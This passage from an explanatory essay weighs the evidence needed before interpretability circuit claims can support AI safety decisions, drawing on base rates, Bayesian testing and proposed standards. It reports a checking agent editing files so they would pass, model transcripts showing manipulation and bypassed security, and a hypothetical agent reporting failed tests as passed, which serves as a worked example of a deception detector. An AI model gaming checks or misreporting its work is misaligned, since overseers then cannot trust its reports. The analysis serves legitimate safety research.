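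No systematic count of failed explanations appears to exist for either field, and the nearest studies did not test whether claims were true. Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers stated their assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so they warn that the results do not show how common unstated assumptions are. In a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the strength of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence offered for each, but a claim can go beyond its evidence and still be true.

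*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closer, because it describes an automated system that reruns interpretability studies done by AI research agents. Many reruns failed for mundane reasons, such as missing software packages. In one study of how a model predicts acronyms, the rerun found an overlapping circuit, but it scored 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. In another study, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the indirect object task, although it had reported a circuit performance of −4.2%. Such checks catch errors in calculation and reporting, but they would not have caught the covariate shift error, because the original batch normalization results were reproducible.

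### Why the tables do not give a failure rate

Surprising failures are memorable, and an explanation that passes another test rarely gets a paper of its own. Suppose someone remembers 12 explanations, of which 9 failed. The apparent failure rate is 75%. Now suppose that people remember 50% of failures but only 10% of successes. The 9 failures then represent 18 actual ones, and the 3 successes represent 30. The true failure rate is

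18 / (18 + 30) = 37.5%

Only the ratio between the two memory rates matters, so the answer is the same whenever failures are five times as likely to be remembered.

The definition of failure matters as much. The next table applies the same fivefold correction to the 24 explanations, treating every revised explanation as five times as likely to come to mind as a standing one:

| What counts as a failure | Share of the 24 cases | Corrected share |
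|---|---|---|
| Any revision | 88% | 58% |
| Overturned or weakened only | 25% | 17% |

The factor of five is an assumption, and failures could even be less likely to be remembered than successes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that many of the field's failures stay hidden. They describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on social media, because he thought the research community would not value a write-up. A published critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, has 2% as many citations as the original. If failures are half as likely to be remembered as successes, 9 remembered failures out of 12 imply a true failure rate of 86%.

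The cases are not independent either. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a ten-member company board whose membership has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might expect to be replaced soon, but all the changes could have happened in one seat while the other nine members stayed. Similarly, batch normalization and Adam's advantage over SGD account for 6 of the 14 revised explanations in the first table, so the count partly reflects how hard those two problems are.

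A proper estimate would start from a random sample. Researchers could draw 100 explanations from the papers accepted at one conference, agree in advance what would count against each, and test them all. If 40 failed, the estimated failure rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Such a study would be expensive for training methods but cheaper for circuits.

### The argument from past failure

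Philosophers of science have long debated whether past failures should make us doubt present theories. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked the view that a theory's success shows it to be approximately true. He listed successful theories whose central entities do not exist, such as the phlogiston theory of burning and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. He guessed that there were half a dozen of these for every successful theory whose entities do exist. He also cited geology between 1920 and 1960, which was successful even though most geologists wrongly believed that the continents did not move sideways.

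People often take Laudan to argue by induction that if six out of seven successful theories of the past were false, a successful theory today is probably false too. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, thinks Laudan meant only to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth. This more limited claim fits training methods well, because batch normalization worked whether or not its explanation was right. The induction is more doubtful, and Laudan accepted that testing it properly would require an extensive search of the historical record.

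Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that even the limited argument is invalid. As Saatsi presents it, his point is that a reliable sign of truth can still produce mostly false positives if true theories are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,100 past theories were true, and that 90% of true theories succeed but only 10% of false ones do. Then 18 true theories and 108 false ones succeeded, which is Laudan's ratio of six to one. If half of today's 1,100 theories are true, the same rates give 495 true successes and 55 false ones. A successful theory today would then be 90% likely to be true, even though success is no more reliable a sign of truth than it used to be.

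Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, applied this objection to both sides. They compare the debate to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of illness. Anyone who ignores how rare the disease is will greatly overestimate that chance. Arguments about science as a whole need a similar base rate, but nobody knows what share of all theories is true. Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular cases, such as whether atoms exist, where independent evidence is available.

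Saatsi replies that Lewis's calculation depends on the number of theories that are both false and unsuccessful, a group that is badly defined. Adding 10,000 unsuccessful theories to the 1,080 false ones would cut the success rate of false theories from 10% to about 1%. Success would then look like a much better sign of truth, but six out of seven successful theories would still be false. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, also rejects the charge that the argument from past failure is a fallacy.

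A past failure rate helps us judge a new claim about a neural network only if it comes from similar claims, and we must still combine it with the evidence for the new claim. This practical lesson from Magnus and Callender holds regardless of who is right about science in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* similarly points out that if past failures were enough to decide whether a new claim is true, there would be no reason to look for evidence.

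The encyclopedia also describes a reply to Laudan that fits the 15 narrowed explanations. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that the parts responsible for an old theory's successes often survived in later theories. Kyle Stanford objects that we identify those parts in hindsight, by looking at which ones we still believe. Machine learning researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing each part of an explanation separately and stating before a new test which parts they expect to survive.

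### Are circuit claims easier to get right?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers know a network's weights exactly, can repeat an experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point. Simon and colleagues say much the same about research on training. Interpretability's larger advantage is that its explanations often take less computation to test. Testing an explanation of a training method usually means training new networks, and the 2026 comparison of Adam and SGD took 200 runs for its main language model alone. Testing a circuit often means running a finished network again with one value changed. The weights also stay fixed between tests, so a second team can examine exactly the same network.

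Tests that are easy to run should expose mistakes sooner. In the tables, the main challenge to an interpretability explanation came after a median of one year, compared with three years for the revised explanations of training methods. But the oldest interpretability claim dates from 2022, so none could have been challenged after 20 years, as the flat minima explanation was. Easy tests also help only if someone runs them, and the one that overturned the covariate shift explanation took three years to appear.

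Saliency maps, an older kind of interpretability method that highlights influential parts of an input, give reason for caution. They became popular before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Leavitt and Morcos describe how many of them closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. In one study, showing people the maps did not help them predict the network's answers, and in another it helped only a little. Some researchers who found flaws in these methods designed better ones, which later turned out to have serious flaws too. Meanwhile, researchers had applied saliency maps to medical images.

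Safety claims are also harder to test than most circuit claims, because they have to cover inputs that nobody has tried. A researcher can check all 14,400 inputs of the five-card shuffling network, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If an explanation fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts would miss the problem 90% of the time, while a service that handles a million prompts a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. Attackers make failures more frequent by searching for the prompts that cause them.

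Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of evidence from interventions. If changing a model's activations changes whether it refuses, the experiment supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it does not show that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks.

The advantage of fixed weights disappears when a developer releases a new model, because even an entirely correct claim about a circuit in one model may provide no evidence about its successor. For example, suppressing awareness of being tested increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but hardly did so in Claude Opus 4.5.

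A broad safety claim therefore combines several claims, and each uncertain one makes the whole less likely to be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a circuit explanation has a 60% chance of being right for ordinary prompts. If it is right, it has a 70% chance of also covering unusual ones, and if it covers those, a 70% chance of holding for the next model. The chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%.

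### How a test should change our confidence

Bayes' rule combines a starting probability with the result of a test:

probability after passing = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior (the starting probability that the explanation is true), t is the share of true explanations that pass the test, and f is the share of false ones that pass. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for interpretability.

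If 40 of 100 new explanations are true, and a test passes 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, then 36 true and 24 false explanations pass. An explanation that passes therefore has a 60% chance of being true. If a stricter test passes the same 36 true explanations but only 3 (5%) of the false ones, that chance rises to 36/39, or 92%.

The stricter test also makes the prior less important:

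| Prior | After passing the easier test | After passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 82% |
| 40% | 60% | 92% |
| 60% | 77% | 96% |

Two people who start with priors of 20% and 60% still disagree widely after an explanation passes the easier test, but both think it is probably true after it passes the stricter one. Uncertainty about the historical failure rate is therefore a good reason to demand stricter tests rather than give up on judging the explanation.

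The fewer false explanations pass a test, the stricter it is. By this standard, the interventions used to support the coset explanation were an easy test, while a compact proof with a tight bound is a strict one. Researchers could measure the pass rates by building networks with known algorithms, writing plausible but false explanations of them, and counting how many pass each test.

A second test helps much less if it shares the first one's weakness. After the easier test, 36 true and 24 false explanations remain. A second, unrelated test with the same pass rates would leave about 32 true and 10 false ones, raising the chance of truth to 77%. If the second test were so similar to the first that 80% of the remaining false explanations passed again, about 19 false ones would remain, and the chance of truth would rise only to 63%. If the second test were identical to the first, the chance of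 truth would stay at 60%.

Testing the explanation of the indirect object circuit on thousands more sentences with one repeated name would not have exposed the flaw that sentences with two repeated names revealed. A second ablation on the same prompts can likewise miss the errors that the first missed. Using the explanation to predict the model's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts provides another chance to find those errors.

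Trying many tests and reporting only a success is worse still. Leavitt and Morcos warn that hand-picked examples and flexible choices of analysis can reinforce a researcher's expectations. If a team tries five unrelated versions of the easier test, a false explanation has a 92% chance of passing at least one, and a true explanation is almost certain to. A reader who hears only about the success should raise a prior of 40% only to 42%. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results. The reader can then count the failed tests too.

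## What evidence should a safety decision require of a circuit claim?

A developer who relies on a wrong circuit claim might release a dangerous model, so a safety decision needs stronger evidence than a research paper usually offers. In 2026, researchers proposed or tried out several standards for such evidence. Each would catch a different error:

| Standard | What it demands | Error it would catch |
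|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A list of the assumptions behind each causal claim | An experiment that supports the claim only if a doubtful assumption holds |
| Continuous public review | A lasting public record of criticism, replications and negative results | A flaw that some researchers know about but most readers don't |
| Rerunning the code | Code and data that other people can run | Reported results that the code does not produce |
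| Lasting statistical guarantees | Error margins that stay valid however often researchers check their results | A lucky score from stopping at the right moment |
| Pass marks fixed in advance | Numerical thresholds set before the analysis | A claim that shrinks to fit a disappointing result |
| Agreement between analyses | The same conclusion from most defensible choices of method | A conclusion that depends on one analyst's settings |

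### Assumptions and public review

A patch can change a model's output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, as the patching illusion showed. A patching experiment therefore supports a causal claim only on the assumption that no such pathway exists. Lin and Liu want authors to state such assumptions. Under their proposal, authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and by what strategy. In the main text, they would number the assumptions, give each one a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Researchers who had to write down "this patch does not activate a dormant pathway" would have a reason to patch the whole layer too, the comparison that exposed the illusion.

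Lin and Liu audited ten papers, then extended the audit to 30, to show that papers rarely state their assumptions. The smaller audit is better evidence because it covered the main texts, though only one person did the coding. In the larger audit, two coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed such a section in the body of a paper. They agreed on the disclosure rating for 57% of the papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Depending on how their disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 of the papers offered a performance score in place of assumptions.

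A stated assumption may be false, and the test that refutes it may come years later. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and comments on a single figure at any time. They mention a blog comment, which few readers of the original paper would ever find, in which a researcher put the indirect object circuit through a stricter test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn people who follow a claim when one it depends on is refuted. Nobody has tried the platform yet. Lan and colleagues concede that it needs active users it does not have, and that checking other people's work currently does little for a researcher's career.

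They illustrate a good audit with an invented medical study. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers claim that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the prompts sound. Rerunning the code alone would have confirmed the study's figures, but the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors measure the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim for clinical use.

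### Rerunning the code

Rerunning code does catch many other problems. *The Story is Not the Science* had an AI agent and human experts use the same checklists to evaluate 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents. The experts found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. It missed, for example, a figure that was presented as an average over several tasks but came from only one. The agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated work and about an hour for human work, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

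The agent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it could not see or run the code, which is good evidence that reading a paper is a poor way to check it. The 51 extra failures are harder to interpret. Some reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The agent also ran every check three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which makes false alarms more likely. Only one expert assessed each project, and the experts had helped write the paper. In early trials the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, so a developer should not let such an agent approve a safety claim unsupervised.

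### Luck and moving targets

A result can be reproducible and still owe something to luck. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 100 prompts, looks at the score, and keeps adding prompts until it rises above 90%. An ordinary error margin assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests beforehand. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple margin of this kind is

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of error, often 0.05. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives margins that hold at every check simultaneously. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which makes the chances of error at all possible checks add up to δ. After 2,000 tests, the margin grows from 0.03 to 0.07, which is the price of looking at the results along the way. A more elaborate version takes account of how little the scores vary and reduces the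 margin to about 0.005.

Asiaee applied this method to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring the activations of a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the original behaviour on average, and 102 tests were enough to guarantee at least 90%. But a circuit of only three heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough for the same guarantee. The guarantee makes it unlikely that either result was due to chance, but it does not show which circuit the model uses.

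It also applies only to the kind of intervention tested. Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping half the units in one layer, then swapped some of their activations for those from other images. The simplified network matched the original in 99% of tests when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate and cannot show that the score captures the true mechanism.

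Researchers can also change their criteria for success after seeing their results. To prevent this, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four pass marks in advance for an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. The explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs and weights within set limits, and predict the effects of patching and ablating components with correlations above 0.99. The mismatch in outputs was 1.74 times the limit, so the explanation failed that test, though without a preset limit researchers might have called the result close agreement.

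A pass mark is useful only if a wrong explanation could miss it, and the other three could hardly be missed. McCann built the explanation out of the trained weights, so the weights matched automatically. The first method's predictions of components' effects correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by definition, apart from small numerical errors. McCann explains this openly and treats predictions across separately trained networks as the real test, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

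### Different analysts, different circuits

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system, and a circuit is one way to describe it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would describe the same circuit. The study used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the metric, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers and how many components it depends on.

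Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The largest group, 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The next largest, 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. Mahale proposes letting a provider file a circuit claim only if a large share of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, well above the 41.1% that supported the most common claim.

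Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods therefore find something real but do not locate it reliably. Even if everyone had used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed.

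These figures come from one task in one small model, and an experienced researcher might reject some of the combinations. Agreement among analysts would not prove a claim, because they could all make the same mistake. But the rule is practical because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analysis is right.

Claims that two models share a circuit have a similar weakness. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Two versions seemed to rely on many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A developer who says that a circuit persists from one model to the next should report how the comparison handled ties.

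### Six levels of evidence

The standards above make individual results more trustworthy. A safety decision also depends on what kind of result they are, which six levels can describe:

| Level | What researchers have to show | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | The circuit's activity goes together with the behaviour on examples not used to find it | A pattern that exists only in the original examples |
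| 2. Effect of intervention | Changing the circuit changes the behaviour | A circuit that carries information the model does not use |
| 3. Specificity against controls | Changing comparable components has less effect, and other abilities survive | General damage to the model |
| 4. Comparison with rivals | The explanation predicts results that rival explanations do not | A circuit with the wrong label |
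| 5. New inputs and models | The result holds in the settings where people will rely on it | A scope that is too wide |
| 6. Prediction | The explanation correctly predicts a behaviour nobody has yet observed | A story fitted to known results |

Levels 1 and 3 need null baselines, because a random network can produce a correlation and removing a random set of components can produce an effect. In one AI-generated project from *The Story is Not the Science*, a claimed circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions failed at level 3, because removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Sheng and Fu had more success when they removed components that one model used for proofs with several rules but not for proofs with one rule. Accuracy fell on the several-rule proofs and stayed mostly intact on the one-rule proofs.

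Mechanistic Validity (2026), an online framework for grading circuit claims, lists which pairs of tests count as independent evidence. Activation patching and weight analysis are one such pair, but setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are not. The framework also treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. This is a sensible rule for safety because excellent ablation results cannot make up for a lack of tests on new inputs.

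Few circuits would reach the top of this scale. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives its highest grade, "validated", only to claims about toy models, such as how a small transformer adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. It gives the second grade to the claim that pairs of attention heads copy repeated text, which is more modest than the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning. The indirect object circuit gets the third grade, "causally suggestive", and Mechanistic Validity rates the evidence for it beyond its original setting as weak. Sparse autoencoder features get the lowest grade, "proposed".

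### Matching evidence to its use

How much evidence is enough depends on what people will do with the claim:

| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Level 1 |
| Supporting other evidence | Levels 1 to 4, plus tests on inputs like those in deployment |
| Carrying a release decision | All six levels, on the model to be released, with the main results repeated by an independent team |

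Level 1 is enough for deciding where to look. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes about the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company flagged training transcripts in which certain dictionary items were unusually active. The flagged transcripts included episodes in which the model manipulated people or bypassed security. One item, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A wrong label would do little harm here, because people can read the transcript and judge the behaviour themselves.

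Supporting evidence usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts interpretability evidence in such arguments if it is independent, reproducible, recent and representative, and covers enough cases. A circuit found in last year's model would not be recent enough. If the safety case would fail without the circuit claim, the claim is more than supporting evidence and has to meet the higher standard.

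Combining evidence into one probability is harder than grading it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to weigh the evidence that Google DeepMind's models cannot scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. The reviewers found the necessary probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another, so they graded the evidence in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They rated the results on stealth as moderate confirmation. That evidence came from tests of behaviour, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. The same disputes would arise over a circuit claim.

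Delaying a release can require weaker evidence than allowing one. Suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and releasing a deceptive model does 50. Delay then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the model is deceptive exceeds 2%. A suggestive circuit that raises this chance from 1% to 5% is enough reason to wait, though it is far from proof. To justify a release, the evidence has to bring the chance below 2%. Developers also hold back models for other reasons, as when Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its increased capabilities.

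A monitor that only raises alarms can skip levels 2 to 4 because its use doesn't depend on a claim about causes. It needs level 1 and thorough testing on new inputs, with a count of the cases it misses. Levels 2 to 4 apply once someone argues that the monitor will also work in untested settings because it reads the circuit that produces the behaviour.

### A worked example: a deception circuit

Suppose a developer studies an AI agent that writes software and reports whether the software's tests passed. In some trials, the agent reports success after receiving results that show the tests failed. The developer finds 12 attention heads that are active in these trials and calls them the deception circuit. The developer wants to release the next version of the agent if the circuit stays inactive during safety tests.

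Mechanistic Validity recommends first checking whether the name refers to a well-defined thing. "Deception" could cover false reports, omissions and role-play, which may have different causes. The developer narrows the definition to cases where the agent has seen the test results and misreports them to the user. The developer then writes down the pass marks for six tests before running them.

A claim of correlation requires the circuit to be more active in false reports than in true ones, including in trials the developer did not use to find it. The claim also fails if the same analysis finds equally good "deception heads" in a network with random weights.

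**Intervention.** The agent misreports 30% of failed tests. If the circuit produces these false reports, switching it off should make them much rarer. If the rate stays at 30% even after the developer also disables heads that could take over the circuit's role, the circuit does not produce the false reports, though it could still be useful as a warning sign.

The evidence should include controls. Suppose switching off the circuit cuts false reports to 5%, and the developer then switches off 99 other sets of 12 heads with similar levels of activity. If false reports fall as much for many of these sets, the effect is not specific to the circuit. The claim also fails if the agent misreports less only because it can no longer write coherent reports.

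**Rivals.** In all the false reports so far, the tests had failed, so the circuit might simply detect failed tests. The two explanations make different predictions:

| What happened | If the circuit signals deception | If the circuit signals failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, agent reports success | Active | Active |
| Tests failed, agent admits it | Quiet | Active |
| Tests passed, agent reports success | Quiet | Quiet |
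| Tests passed, agent reports failure | Active | Quiet |

The developer has tested only the first and third rows, which don't distinguish between the explanations. If the circuit is just as active when the agent honestly admits failure, the deception label is wrong. The developer should also test honest mistakes, for example by giving the agent a faulty test log. A circuit that responds to those detects false statements, whether or not they are meant to deceive.

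**New inputs and models.** The circuit should also be active when the agent misreports results in another language, or misreports them without having been set up to. If any kind of deception leaves the circuit inactive, inactivity can't be treated as a sign of safety. Even if the circuit is active in all of 300 varied test cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to cases like those tested.

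The developer must repeat the tests on the new version, because the circuit may have changed. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of a small Pythia model and applied them to separately trained copies. The autoencoders reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess would have, until McCann rotated the activations to align them. A detector moved to another model can therefore fail to activate because it is measuring the wrong directions.

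**Prediction.** Suppose the developer claims that the circuit weighs the reward for finishing a task against the risk of being caught. If so, the agent should misreport less when it knows that the user can see the test log. Before testing this, the developer predicts that false reports will drop from 30% to below 10% and that the circuit's activity will fall. If false reports stay as common, the explanation is wrong. If people who know nothing about the circuit predict the drop equally well, the test supports a view of the agent's behaviour but provides little evidence for the claim about the circuit.

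Passing the first test would justify reading the flagged transcripts. Passing the first four, and the part of the fifth that covers new inputs, would make an active circuit good supporting evidence of deception. The release plan needs more evidence because it treats an inactive circuit as a sign that the model is not being deceptive. Another circuit might produce false reports too, so the developer would have to plant many kinds of deception in copies of the new version and count how often the circuit stays inactive.

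### Objections to standards

Checklists can create false confidence. Lan and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation offers evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of the indirect object circuit satisfied eight, but the tool checks only whether the text mentions evidence, not whether the evidence is right. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can inflate two common measures of explanation quality without changing the explanations. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Lan and colleagues reply that passing an audit should raise confidence in a study without certifying it. A better safeguard is to specify a result that would fail each checklist item, and to test the checklist on explanations known to be false.

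Strict rules could also slow down exploration. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and free of arbitrary thresholds, and that starting early will show where researchers disagree. The levels also protect exploration, because someone exploring a hypothesis needs only the first. Stricter tests often take modest work, at least for small models. Asiaee needed about 100 runs of GPT-2 small for a guarantee. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers software that runs six checks on a circuit with a single command. The software includes several checks partly because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. But nobody has shown how much work all six levels would take for a circuit in one of the largest models, and planting and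 testing many kinds of deception could take a lot.

None of the levels requires a full explanation, which may be unattainable. McCann's bracket-checking network has only about 104,000 weights, and the explanation of it still fell short of its target for matching the network's outputs. A developer can instead make a narrow claim about one behaviour and test it thoroughly. If even that claim fails, the developer should base the decision on other evidence, such as tests of behaviour and limits on what the model can access, rather than lower the standard.

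A final objection is that usefulness matters more than the true mechanism. In an example from Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a method for editing facts in language models works, although the evidence that the edited layers store those facts is weak. Lin and Liu's rules would allow such a tool if its developers described what it does without making a causal claim. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" is also a claim that needs a definition and representative tests. The true mechanism still matters where such tests are impossible, for example if a model behaves well until it gains access to something unavailable during testing.
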